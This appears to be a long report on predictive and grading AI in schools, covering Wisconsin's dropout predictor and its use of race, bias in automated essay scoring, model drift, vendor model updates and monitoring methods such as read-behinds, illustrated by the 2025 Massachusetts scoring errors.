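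So the DEWS high-risk list could include too many Black students who would graduate and still rank those who needed help too low. The Markup raised both concerns. Which problem did more harm depends on whether flagged students got help or only a label, and nobody recorded that. The Markup's summary also said that DEWS had no effect on graduation among high-risk students. That claim is too strong, because the later published estimate doesn't rule out a modest gain.

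The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the system was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". She told The Markup that Wisconsin needs such tools because its education system is systemically racist. The department also told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS uses the past to predict the future in order to "change course in the present". This is a reasonable defence of measuring unequal outcomes, but it does not explain why equally at-risk students should get different scores.

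### Race as an input

DEWS used each student's race as an input, and many of the people it affected did not know. According to The Markup, the department's guide for schools did not mention it. This lack of disclosure is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because a counsellor who also adjusts for a student's background may be counting it twice.

The usual argument for including race is that it makes predictions more accurate, but the gain can be negligible. A reporter interviewed on PBS's *Here and Now* said researchers had found that race improved predictions, which is plausible in a state with such unequal graduation rates. But in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu and Lee (2021) used the records of 93,457 college students to build models with and without gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in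 the family to attend college, and found that adding these attributes did not change overall accuracy.

Calibration is a better argument for including race. Suppose that among students who miss 20 days of school, 30% of one racial group and 10% of another do not finish on time. If the groups are the same size, a model that does not use race will give all of these students a 20% risk. It will understate the risk in the first group, whose members may then miss out on help. A model that includes race can give each group the right figure. The benefit may be small in practice. Yu and Lee found that including protected attributes improved fairness only marginally, though they still concluded that it was preferable to include them. DEWS also shows that adding race does not guarantee calibration.

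The main objection to using race as an input is that two students with otherwise identical records get different scores because of their race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Markup (2023) that under American civil-rights law a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout may well be such an interest, but the case for using race is much weaker if nobody can show that the predictions help.

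Students also object to the label itself. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote that they were shocked to learn about the system. Newton thought calling students "high risk" would discourage those who were already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use the data to improve schools like the ones she had attended in Milwaukee. Her idea resembles the school-level targeting that Perdomo and colleagues propose.

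The predictions would still be related to race if race were deleted from the inputs. DEWS also used family income, suspensions and the share of non-White students in a child's year group, all of which are related to race in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues found that among students in the same school environment, race was only weakly related to graduation. The school data therefore already contained much of the predictive information in race, and most of the gap in flag rates would probably remain without the race column. Deleting every related input would also remove attendance and test scores, leaving little to predict with.

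On this evidence, including race in the model seems to improve accuracy only a little, so a district should want proof of better calibration on its own students before it accepts unequal treatment. The district needs to keep data on race whether or not the model uses it, because none of these tests can be run without that data.

### Testing a grading engine

Even when an essay doesn't state the writer's race or first language, a model may be able to infer them. Joanna Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang found that GPT-4o was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than an essay's score. The gaps between its scores and human scores also varied with the ethnicity it predicted. The researchers could not determine which aspects of the writing were responsible.

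Average scores alone cannot show whether an engine is biased against a group of students, because groups may differ in how well they write. The usual solution is to compare essays that human graders scored the same. If human graders gave a 3 to a set of essays from each of two groups, and the engine's average is 2.9 for one group's essays and 2.6 for the other's, the 0.3 gap needs an explanation.

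Matching essays on a single human score can create a gap between groups where there is no bias. In a group with few strong writers, more of the essays scored 3 got that score from a generous marker. An engine that predicts the average marker's score well will give those essays less than 3 and seem biased against the group. Johnson and Zhang therefore matched essays on an estimate of the human true score, which is the average score many markers would give.

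Comparing kappas between groups can also mislead, because kappa is lower when a group's scores are bunched together. In a study of English-test essays discussed below, kappa was lowest for German speakers, at .53, although the engine put 76.5% of their essays in the right band, about the same share as for other groups.

None of these methods can detect a bias that the engine copies from human markers, because a copied bias leaves no gap after matching. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang, which found that an engine reproduced the bias against English learners in human scores and added none of its own. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the scores, such as results on a later test or a second marking by specialists in English learners' writing.

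### English learners and first languages

Guo and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They compared the score gap between English learners and other students when the model did the scoring with the gap when humans did. They found no significant difference between the two gaps on questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners.

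The statistical test could not have found a significant result for the middle-sized questions, because there were only five of them. With five pairs, the test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level even if the engine widens the gap on every question. The estimated changes were small, which is more reassuring than the lack of significance.

On questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, the mix of training answers affected the score gap between English learners and other students. The median gap was 0.49 points in the human scores and 0.47 for an engine trained on the natural mix of students. Training on equal numbers of English learners and others reduced it to 0.37, with almost the same accuracy. Guo and colleagues treat this reduction as a distortion because they take the human gap as correct. It could be an improvement if the human markers were too harsh on English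 learners, but we can't tell from the scores whether they were.

An average gap can also hide what happens to the top-scoring students. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied top-scoring English learners on five questions from the same science test. They trained BERT on about 1,400 answers per question, to simulate having little data, and tested it on many more. The model widened the gap between English learners and other students in the share getting the top score by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap.

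Top-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of the answers, so the engine could do well on average while learning what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite other students' strong answers in the style of English learners, keeping the content. Adding 20 of these artificial answers per question reduced the widening on four of the five questions, with almost no change in accuracy. The method assumes that content and style can be separated, which is more reasonable for a short science answer than for an essay where language is part of what the test measures.

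Larger language models also show gaps. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 scored essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, the model scored speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It placed 52% of the European group's low-rated essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

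The number of training essays from each language did not explain the pattern. Gayed suggests that the model may be reacting to features of language that the rubric does not reward, or that the bands may be too broad and European speakers' essays really were nearer the top of each band.

Gayed's figures give some support to the second explanation. Ranking the languages by the share of essays that people rated high gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within a band. Hindi speakers, who are not in the European group, had many high-rated essays and generous scores, while Italian speakers had fewer high-rated essays and no advantage. Imprecise matching would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not rule out bias. Testing for bias would require the original human scores, and the public data contain only the bands.

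*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Using more than 25,000 student essays, it found that GPT-4o could partly infer a writer's first-language background. The model's scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. That could mean the model scores writers differently once it identifies them as non-native. But the essays easiest to identify as non-native may also contain the most unusual English, which could make them harder to score whatever the model infers.

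### Groups too small to test

In Gayed's study, only 15 essays by German speakers had a low human rating, and the model agreed on three of them (20%). With so few essays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 50%. Many state-test questions also have too few answers to test on. Wang and colleagues report that among typical questions with about 200 answers from English learners, about 60% have ten or fewer top-scoring answers from those students. If developers hold back a fifth of the answers for testing, they have at most about three top-scoring answers from English learners to test on.

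Testing dropout predictors for fairness also requires large groups. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, a researcher needs about 430 on-time graduates in each group. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Data Elements and Equity 2023* (2023), American Indian students make up 1% of the state's enrolment, or about 650 students per grade. A statewide test is barely possible for them, and few districts could run one. Pacific Islander students' share of enrolment rounds to 0%, so even the state could not run the test for them with a single year's data.

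Combining characteristics such as race and sex makes the groups even smaller, but testing each characteristic separately can hide a disparity. Suppose that, among students who will graduate, a model wrongly flags 5% of Black girls, 15% of Black boys, 15% of White girls and 5% of White boys. If the four groups are the same size, the false alarm rate is 10% for each race and each sex, so separate tests by race and sex would show no disparity.

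Testing every combination of groups creates other problems. Five racial groups, two sexes, and yes-or-no categories for disability, low income and English-learner status make 80 combinations. Most would contain too few students for a reliable test. With 80 tests at the 5% level, about four would also look significant by chance alone.

Privacy rules also limit what outsiders can check. Values for the smallest groups were removed from The Markup's data because a published number might identify a student, so nobody outside the department could test how DEWS treated those groups.

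One partial solution is to combine several years of data. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *An Overview of WI Racial Equity Reports* describes using three years because one year may be an aberration but a repeated finding is a pattern. This works less well for a predictor like DEWS, which the state retrained every year. Three years of its scores come from three different models, and averaging them could hide a fault in one model.

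## How systems and students change after launch

A test of accuracy or fairness applies only to the model version and students tested. Wisconsin deliberately replaced its model every year, but other changes happen without anyone at a school choosing them.

| Change | What moves | Who decides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen model meets new students or tasks | The students, their work or the test | Often nobody, though officials choose new test questions | Nobody, unless someone checks |
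| Scheduled retraining | The model's weights | The developer or the education authority | Whoever the authority chooses to inform |
| Learning during use | The weights, after each case or batch of cases | The developer, in advance | Usually nobody, for any single change |
| An update to a vendor's language model | The model underneath the grading tool | The AI company | Its direct customers, if it announces the update |
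| A prediction alters the outcome | Students' chances of finishing | The staff who act on a flag | Nobody, unless the school records the help it gave |

### Drift in symbols

Drift is a change over time in the students, their work or the link between inputs and outcome that makes a model less accurate. Let X stand for a student's inputs and Y for the target. P(X) describes how common each set of inputs is, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome for a student with those inputs. Together they describe the data a model learns from:

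P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Either part can change.

| | Grading engine | Dropout predictor |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) changes | Students start typing their essays and write longer ones, but a given essay still deserves the same score. | More families move house, but a student who has changed schools twice is as likely to finish as before. |
| P(Y \| X) changes | Markers become stricter about evidence, so the same essay now gets a 2 instead of a 3. | The school hires a good tutor, so students who fail algebra are now more likely to finish. |

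A change in P(X) alone, known as covariate shift, may do little harm. If a predictor correctly gives a 40% dropout risk to students who have changed schools twice, it is still correct when there are twice as many of them, although the school gets a longer list of at-risk students. But a model may do badly on new students or essays that are unlike anything in its training data. A change in P(Y | X), known as concept shift, is worse because the relationship the model learned between X and Y no longer holds.

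In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X). Adding older and older training data did no harm when only P(X) had changed over the years, but lowered accuracy when P(Y | X) had changed.

*Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* also lists label shift, where the base rate P(Y) changes but students with each outcome have the same kinds of records as before. Suppose the share of students who do not finish rises from 10% to 15% in this way. A student the model rates at 20% risk now has a risk of about 28%. The model still ranks students in the right order, but a school with a fixed threshold will miss more students who need help.

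### New essay questions in New Hampshire

In 2024, New Hampshire went back to human scoring for its writing tests in grades three to eight, after at least five years of using an engine to score most essays. Gibson reports in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that the state had new prompts that its vendor, Cambium, had not yet trained the engine to score. Some prompts asked for a different kind of writing, such as a story instead of a persuasive essay. An engine that had learned to reward a clear thesis and supporting reasons could have given a good story a low score because it lacked them.

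The state could avoid this problem because its own officials had changed the test and so knew in advance. They planned to have people score the test for that year only, then train the next engine on those scores. This approach requires a year of full human scoring whenever the state replaces its prompts. Texas avoids that by trying out its questions beforehand, but its engine then starts with answers that may be two years old, from students who knew the test did not count.

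### Attendance and grades in the pandemic

The unplanned changes that came with Covid-19 affected several inputs at once. A school that taught online might have counted a student as present if she logged on for five minutes. Her attendance rate could be an excellent 95%, but that figure would no longer mean what it had meant for the earlier students whose data trained the model.

England's A-level grades rose sharply in 2020, after the government abandoned calculated grades. Some students who got an A that year would have got a B a year earlier, so a university dropout predictor trained on earlier students would probably have underestimated the risk that some of them would drop out.

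*Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift* tested several models on data from a period when the pandemic changed students' study habits. A linear regression with only two hand-picked inputs was more accurate than commonly used models with many inputs, and its errors were less biased. A complex model can learn patterns that hold only for the years it was trained on, so its accuracy can fall further when later years differ. But Yao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and Wilson, which found that models of student retention could still be useful under certain conditions despite the pandemic.

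### When fluent prose stops being a sign of skill

Grading engines often use grammar, organisation and word choice as indirect evidence of good reasoning. This worked reasonably well when students wrote alone, because those who wrote fluently also tended to argue well. Students can now get fluent prose from a chatbot without having a good argument.

*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) describes an ETS study that used the writing task from the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. AI-generated essays did better than human-written ones on language features, even when their arguments were fairly limited. ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, gave the AI-generated essays higher scores than trained human raters did. On average, essays now deserve lower scores than e-rater's training essays with the same measured features, which is a change in P(Y | X).

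Hao argues that the result does not show a flaw in e-rater, because developers built it for essays that people wrote themselves. That fairly explains how the problem arose, but a teacher who uses such an engine on homework today still gets inflated scores. Hao suggests that engines give more weight to evidence and reasoning, and screen for AI-written essays where the rules forbid them. The problem is less likely in supervised state tests, because schools can block chatbots in the exam room.

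### How models do on later students

Dropout predictors are usually tested on students from the same years as the training data, which cannot show how well they will work in later years. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, followed two models in use at Siberian Federal University in Russia. Both predicted whether a student would fail at least one course that semester.

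Researchers trained one model on the records of 38,550 students from 2018 to 2021, including age, field of study and earlier grades. When they applied it unchanged to students from 2022 to 2024, its performance declined only slightly.

The other model used clicks and marks from the university's online courses, and it did much worse. The table shows, among students who failed a course, the share the model had flagged.

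| Semester | Training year, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 99% | 58% | 69% |
| Spring | 99% | 74% | not reported |

Drift explains part of the decline. Lecturers redesign their online courses, so 50 clicks may reflect hard work one year and a confusing menu the next. But Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the model was also *overfitted*, meaning that it had learned accidental details of the 2022 data. The autumn figures support this conclusion, because with steady drift alone the model should have done worse in 2024 than in 2023, but it did better.

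The researchers tried to repair the model by simplifying it and removing the inputs whose usefulness had changed most. The repaired model used nine inputs and performed modestly better on later students. It was only slightly better than the model based on student records, so the university gained little from the extra click data.

Smaller losses, like the one in Wisconsin, are also common. Da Silva and colleagues report an AUC of .84 for their model of weekly withdrawal risk, and above .76 on five course runs held out of training.

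Retraining on newer data may help, but it is hard to know how much old data to keep. Yao and colleagues studied 1.3 million students who entered 23 American community colleges between 2010 and 2021. They predicted which of the 2021 entrants would return for a second year, starting with recent training data and adding earlier years one at a time. The older data helped a little at some colleges and made no difference at others, while at the rest accuracy rose at first and then fell. Concept shift was clearly linked to lower accuracy only among the models with the most training data. The Siberian researchers got slight improvements whether they used all past years or only the latest one. They chose the latest year, in case the oldest data became misleading.

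### Does a fair model stay fair?

A model can become less accurate for one group alone if the link between inputs and outcome changes only for that group, a change known as concept shift. When Yao and colleagues simulated this, accuracy fell for that group and rose slightly for the other, because the model's weights moved to fit the other group better. In real college data, they compared four groups defined by sex and by whether students belonged to an underrepresented minority. The model's accuracy differed more between groups when concept shift did too. No group was consistently the worst off.

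Researchers disagree about which changes matter most. Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When the Past != The Future*, found that unfairness rose in proportion to drift, and that changes in the inputs had the largest effect. Yao and colleagues found no significant link between unequal changes in the inputs and unequal accuracy. Deho et al. (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, found that drift could seriously damage models designed to be fair, but that the size of the drift did not predict the size of the damage. A district therefore has to rerun the fairness tests on its predictor even when its students have changed only a little.

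Some gaps in accuracy come from missing data rather than drift. In the autumn, the Siberian model based on student records scored 16% to 20% lower for first-year students than for older ones. The score combines the share of failing students the model finds with the share of its flags that are right. First-years had no university grades yet, so the most useful inputs were blank. The gap closed each spring, when their first grades arrived. Retraining would not fix this, but the researchers suggest filling the blanks with entrance exam results.

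### What "does not learn" rules out

Texas officials say the state's grading engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. If so, scoring one essay cannot change the score of a later one. But the engine's accuracy can still drift as students change, so even with fixed weights it could score essays well in 2022 and badly in 2024.

The Texas Education Agency says the engine was reprogrammed during the spring 2024 tests so that its scores would reflect how students were writing and how people were scoring that spring. Changes in student writing are drift in P(X), and changes in how people score a given answer are drift in P(Y | X). The new training data came from a random tenth of the first answers for which human scores were available. These answers were more recent than the field-test answers, although students who tested early may differ from those who tested later.

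The seventh-grade essay question shows a possible sign of drift. Each version of the engine had its own confidence cut-off, set at the lowest tenth of a sample of human-scored answers. If the live essays had resembled those samples, the two versions together would have sent at most about 20% of them to a person for low confidence, but they sent 24.3%. At least one version therefore gave low confidence values to more than a tenth of the live essays. Drift could explain this, as could a cut-off based on too small a sample.

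In 2026 the agency told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine does not match human scoring well enough, the state pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers. But in 2024 the developers routinely reprogrammed every model, including those that were performing well. A state could do both, but parents would need to know which applied in a given year to understand how a score was produced.

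Neither Texas's engine nor Wisconsin's predictor learned during use. An engine that did might adjust its weights every time a human scorer corrected it. Two identical essays could then get different scores an hour apart, without any official having approved the change.

A language model can behave somewhat like this even though its weights are fixed, because earlier essays and marks in a chat can influence later ones. That may be why Kay and colleagues got the most inflated marks when ChatGPT marked every essay in one chat. Starting a new chat for each essay removes this effect.

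### When a vendor updates its language model

A school that grades with a commercial language model may have no control over when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested how much this matters with 12 models, including five pairs of older and newer versions. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score |
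|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would have seen its average score fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. With the newer version, agreement with human scores improved in two of the five pairs, worsened in two and showed no clear change in the other.

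Sunkavalli ran all the models through one company's platform, so some of the differences may come from the software around the models. The versions had separate names, so the researcher could tell them apart, but a school may not be able to. Some model names point to whichever version the vendor currently offers, and the supplier of a grading tool can switch models without changing how the tool looks.

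Fixing the version in the contract helps only while the vendor keeps that version available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score a second set in English. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) concludes that, because models are frequently updated and retired, consistent assessment depends on infrastructure as well as good prompts. A testing company can avoid forced updates by choosing a model with downloadable weights and running the same copy throughout.

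An update can also affect some students more than others. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026), three OpenAI models scored 1,200 statements from applicants to an undergraduate research programme. Their scores differed little on strong statements but by an average of four points or more on those with total scores below 10. GPT-4o tended to give weak statements higher scores than the newer GPT-5.2 did. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct such a change.

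More recent models still differ in how harshly they grade. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same projects, which language models had also written. GPT-6 Sol gave an average of 58%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-6 Luna 63%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash often gave the maximum. When the same model graded a project three times, its scores differed by almost four percentage points on average. The results may not carry over to students' work, but they suggest that replacing one model with another will still change marks.

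### When a prediction changes the outcome

The more a dropout predictor helps students, the more it can distort the data later used to retrain it. Suppose that 100 students a year at a school miss at least 20 days, and that 50 of them would graduate on time without help. The model learns that such students have a 50% risk of not graduating on time. The school gives a tutor to every student whose risk is above 40%, and 80 of the 100 graduate on time. A model retrained on these results would estimate the risk for such students at 20%, so the school would stop flagging them even though half would still not graduate on time without help.

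If the school retrains the model only on students who had the tutor, the model will predict a 20% risk for students who miss 20 days, because tutoring lowered the risk for the students in its training data. The next students with the same attendance then get no flag and no tutor, and only 50 of them graduate.

Older data in the training set delay this but may not prevent it. Imagine a model trained on five year groups at a time, as Wisconsin's was. Once two of the five have had the tutor, the risk it learns is

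(3 × 50% + 2 × 20%) / 5 = 38%

This is already below the school's threshold. Because students take years to graduate, staff might not notice the mistake until several more year groups have gone without help.

A harmful response to a flag has the opposite effect. If teachers expect less of flagged students and only 40 of the 100 graduate, the retrained model learns a 60% risk. Its predictions will then look accurate partly because the flags lowered students' chances of graduating.

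If the developers record who had the tutor, they can estimate the risk for students without one. But if every frequently absent student had the tutor, the developers have no recent data on how such students do without one. Allocating scarce places by lottery would provide some. In Wisconsin, researchers could not establish that the high-risk label changed graduation rates, so this kind of feedback may have been weak there.

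Grading engines can also change what they measure. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thought she had once used AI to score her students' practice essays, to give them feedback from the kind of grader they would face in the state test. If many teachers do this, students may start to write in ways they expect the engine to reward. Texas does hide the engine's scores from its human scorers, so those scores cannot influence the human scores that developers use to train the next version.

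### Freeze the model or update it?

The argument for freezing a grading engine is that scores should mean the same thing for everyone. If the same essay would get a 3 in April and a 2 in May, the student graded in May has a legitimate complaint. Schools also compare results from year to year, and in Texas those results affect the schools' ratings. But a frozen engine may keep applying a standard that no longer fits what students write, which is the argument for updating it.

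Texas usually publishes its state test questions after using them and trains a separate model for each new question, so it can't keep one engine unchanged for years. Comparisons between years therefore depend on people applying the rubric the same way each time. Within a single test, the state can update the engine fairly only if it rescores all answers with the new version, except those scored by people or fixed rules, as it did in 2024.

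Schools that grade essays with language models can reduce the effect of an update by having people score a sample of essays and adjusting each version's scores to match theirs. In Sunkavalli's tests, adjusting both versions with 100 essays removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point fall. Individual scores remained unreliable, with the models' typical error falling only from 191 points to 160. A school could compare this year's average with last year's, but it shouldn't rely on the adjusted scores alone to decide who passes.

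The case for updating is stronger for dropout predictors. A counsellor deciding which of this year's students to call has little need for a 40% risk to mean what it meant three years ago. A district that reports its number of "high-risk" students each year does need a fixed standard, but it could keep an old version running for that purpose. Before switching to a new version, a district should test it on the most recent students with known outcomes, because retraining brought only slight gains in Siberia and can produce a model that treats a warning sign as harmless. If a simple rule based on absences and failed courses predicts those students' outcomes as well, the district may be better off with the rule, which staff can understand and correct when circumstances change.

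## Monitoring scores and predictions in use

A grading engine or dropout predictor that has become inaccurate keeps producing scores that look normal. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such faults silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. To find them, staff have to compare the scores with other evidence, such as a person's score for the same essay or whether the student later graduated.

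### Checks on a grading engine

A read-behind starts with a random sample of the essays the engine has scored. A trained person scores each one without seeing the engine's score. Staff then compare the two sets of scores by their average, exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Read-behinds are good at detecting a general shift. If the gap between the engine's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 400 second scores are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.08 points. Staff would easily notice an engine that had become half a point too harsh, but they could not tell from the gap alone whether the engine had become harsher or the people more generous. A read-behind is also poor at detecting errors that affect one essay in 500, and it cannot detect a bias that the engine and the human scorers share.

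In double scoring, every essay gets two scores. In grade 10 in Massachusetts, one comes from the engine and one from a person. The testing company ACT (2026) also uses an engine for one of the two scores on its college admission test essays. It had about 14,000 hand-scored essays from several questions to train and test an engine that could also score answers to new questions of the same kind. A second score from a person is especially useful for new questions, because the engine may never have seen an answer to them. If the two scores are far apart, a senior scorer can read the essay before the student gets a result. Double scoring can catch errors on individual essays that a sample would miss, but a person has to read every essay, which removes much of the saving.

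In Texas, the engine agreed poorly with human scorers on the low-confidence answers it routed to them, which the Texas Education Agency took as a sign that routing was picking out the answers that needed human scoring. Staff should keep these answers out of the read-behind statistics, because including them would make the engine look worse than it is on ordinary essays. A sudden rise in the share of routed answers can be a warning that students' writing has changed. Routing can't catch an answer that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

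Staff can also mix answers that experts have already scored into the queue of live ones. This shows whether a human scorer has become stricter since training. A frozen engine with no randomness should give each of these answers the same score every time. If a score changes, somebody has changed the engine, its settings or the software that delivers essays to it. Prompted language models can vary a little from run to run, so a school would need to track the average score on perhaps 200 such answers. That would probably have revealed the 133-point fall that Sunkavalli measured between two versions of Claude.

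The pre-scored answers must not appear in the training data and must go through the same steps as students' essays. If staff enter them directly into the engine, they will miss a fault that cuts off the end of each essay during upload. Because the answers never change, staff also cannot use them to detect that the engine scores students' current writing poorly.

The easiest check is to compare score distributions over time. If 3% of essays usually get a zero but 12% do one day, something has probably gone wrong. This check uses every essay and needs no extra scoring, but the distribution may also change because the students are different, for instance if weaker schools test later in the month. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave the distribution looking normal.

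### Rescoring old answers

To check whether scoring has changed from one year to the next, a testing programme can have this year's scorers mark a selection of last year's answers again. The answers are the same, so a general change in their scores should come from the scoring. However, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the way staff select the answers can create an apparent change or hide a real one.

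An invented question, scored either 1 or 2, shows how. Last year 80% of answers got a 1 and 20% got a 2. Second scorers read some of the answers that same year. Because scorers are not perfectly consistent, they gave a 2 to 10% of the answers first scored 1, and a 1 to 40% of those first scored 2. In every 100 answers, that makes eight rises and eight falls, so the average stayed the same.

This year the programme rescores 100 of the old answers.

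| Answers selected | This year's scorers | Rise from 1 to 2 | Fall from 2 to 1 | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | As strict as last year's | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | As strict as last year's | 5 | 20 | −0.15 |
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | More generous | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, scoring seems to have become stricter although nothing has changed. Many of the answers scored 2 were lucky to get that score, and the sample contains far more of them than last year's answers did. A paired t-test, the usual test for this kind of data, would show the drop as statistically significant. In the third row, the scorers are more generous, but the way the sample was selected hides it.

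The remedy is to compare like with like. Of last year's answers with a first score of 2, 40% fell on a second reading in the same year. If 40% fall again this year, nothing has changed, however many 2s are in the sample. Donoghue and Sgammato make this comparison separately for each score k and then combine the results. The version that did best in their tests is

E = Σ wₖ(bₖ − aₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

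Here wₖ is the share of last year's answers with a first score of k, aₖ is the average second score those answers got last year, bₖ is their average score this year, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference between aₖ and bₖ. An E above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence that the scoring has drifted.

In the third row of the table, answers scored 1 now average 1.2 on rescoring, up from 1.1, and answers scored 2 average 1.8, up from 1.6. The weighted change is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points. If last year's second scores also came from 50 answers at each score, E is about 2.0, so the test barely detects the change, which the plain average did not show.

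Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 set-ups, 1,000 times each. When staff picked equal numbers of answers from each score, the usual tests reported drift far too often where there was none. The corrected test falsely reported drift only about 2% of the time and detected 79% of real changes on average. It almost always found a change in strictness as large as one standard deviation in the quality of the answers. Smaller changes were harder to find, especially with only 50 answers. The tests also often missed changes in how sharply scorers separate good answers from weak ones when average strictness stayed the same.

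A sample that matches last year's distribution avoids the problem even with the usual tests. But if only 2% of answers got the top score, a sample of 200 would contain about four of them, too few to show how scorers are misreading the rubric for that score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US-wide test, therefore combines the two kinds of sample.

The same problem arises when a state compares engine scores with human ones, or a new engine with an old one. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out that even two configurations from one pipeline can give different scores to the same answer. After rebuilding an engine, though, developers can avoid sampling by running both versions on every stored answer, which takes only computer time.

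Rescoring with the same frozen engine provides no information if the engine always gives a response the same score. Texas trains a separate engine for each question and rarely reuses questions. There, the method is more useful for checking whether human scorers have kept to the same standard, because each new engine is trained on their scores, but it does not show which year's standard was right.

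### The 2025 Massachusetts errors

Massachusetts tested its automated scoring engine before relying on it. After a pilot on one essay question, the state had the engine rescore close to 400,000 answers from its 2018 tests, according to the state education department's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (Massachusetts DESE, 2019). The engine met the department's criteria for consistency and accuracy on nearly all measures.

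In the summer of 2025, the state gave districts preliminary results and a period to report anything that looked wrong. The files, sent through the testing contractor, Cognia (2025), gave a score for each question and a total. They used a blank for an unanswered question and a dash for one not yet scored, so a zero looked like a genuine score.

In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit her students' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

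Cognia investigated and had the affected essays rescored. It also looked again at the score distributions of randomly selected batches. By early August the problem was fixed, before families would normally receive full reports in the fall. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reported that about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays had wrong scores. (MCAS is the state's testing programme.)

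The department also said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That does not fit the total of 1,400 essays, which is nearly ten per district. The smaller figure may be a count of something else, such as students whose overall result changed.

The wrong scores made up 0.19% of the essays (1,400 of 750,000). If people had read a random 10% of the essays, they would have read 75,000, including about 140 with wrong scores. If the engine and a human reader normally agree exactly on 70% of essays, disagreeing on all 140 would lower agreement in the sample only to 69.9%. Chance alone can easily move that figure by 0.3 points in either direction.

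An alert can instead track large gaps on individual essays. One of the three Lowell essays received a badly wrong score. If a third of the 140 essays were off by four points or more, the sample would contain about 47 such errors. Suppose gaps that large normally occur on one essay in 1,000, or 75 in the sample. The count would then rise to about 122, far more than chance would explain. A supervisor who read each of these essays might notice the problem without the count, because a good essay with a zero is hard to overlook.

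These calculations illustrate the two kinds of check, but they cannot explain why the state's real checks missed the errors. The department described the cause as a technical issue, and such a fault might have been concentrated in a few batches. The calculations also treat all essays alike, but in grade 10 a person scores every essay.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check one essay in ten may not be enough for such important results. Checking two in ten would let staff find and correct about 280 of the 1,400 errors instead of 140. The errors would still be 0.19% of the sample, so they would lower average agreement no more than before. Choosing more carefully which essays to read might help more. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) proposes picking answers for a second human score based on how well engine and human scores have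 agreed so far. A state could also have people read every essay of more than 100 words that gets a zero. It would still need a random sample to measure how well the engine scores overall.

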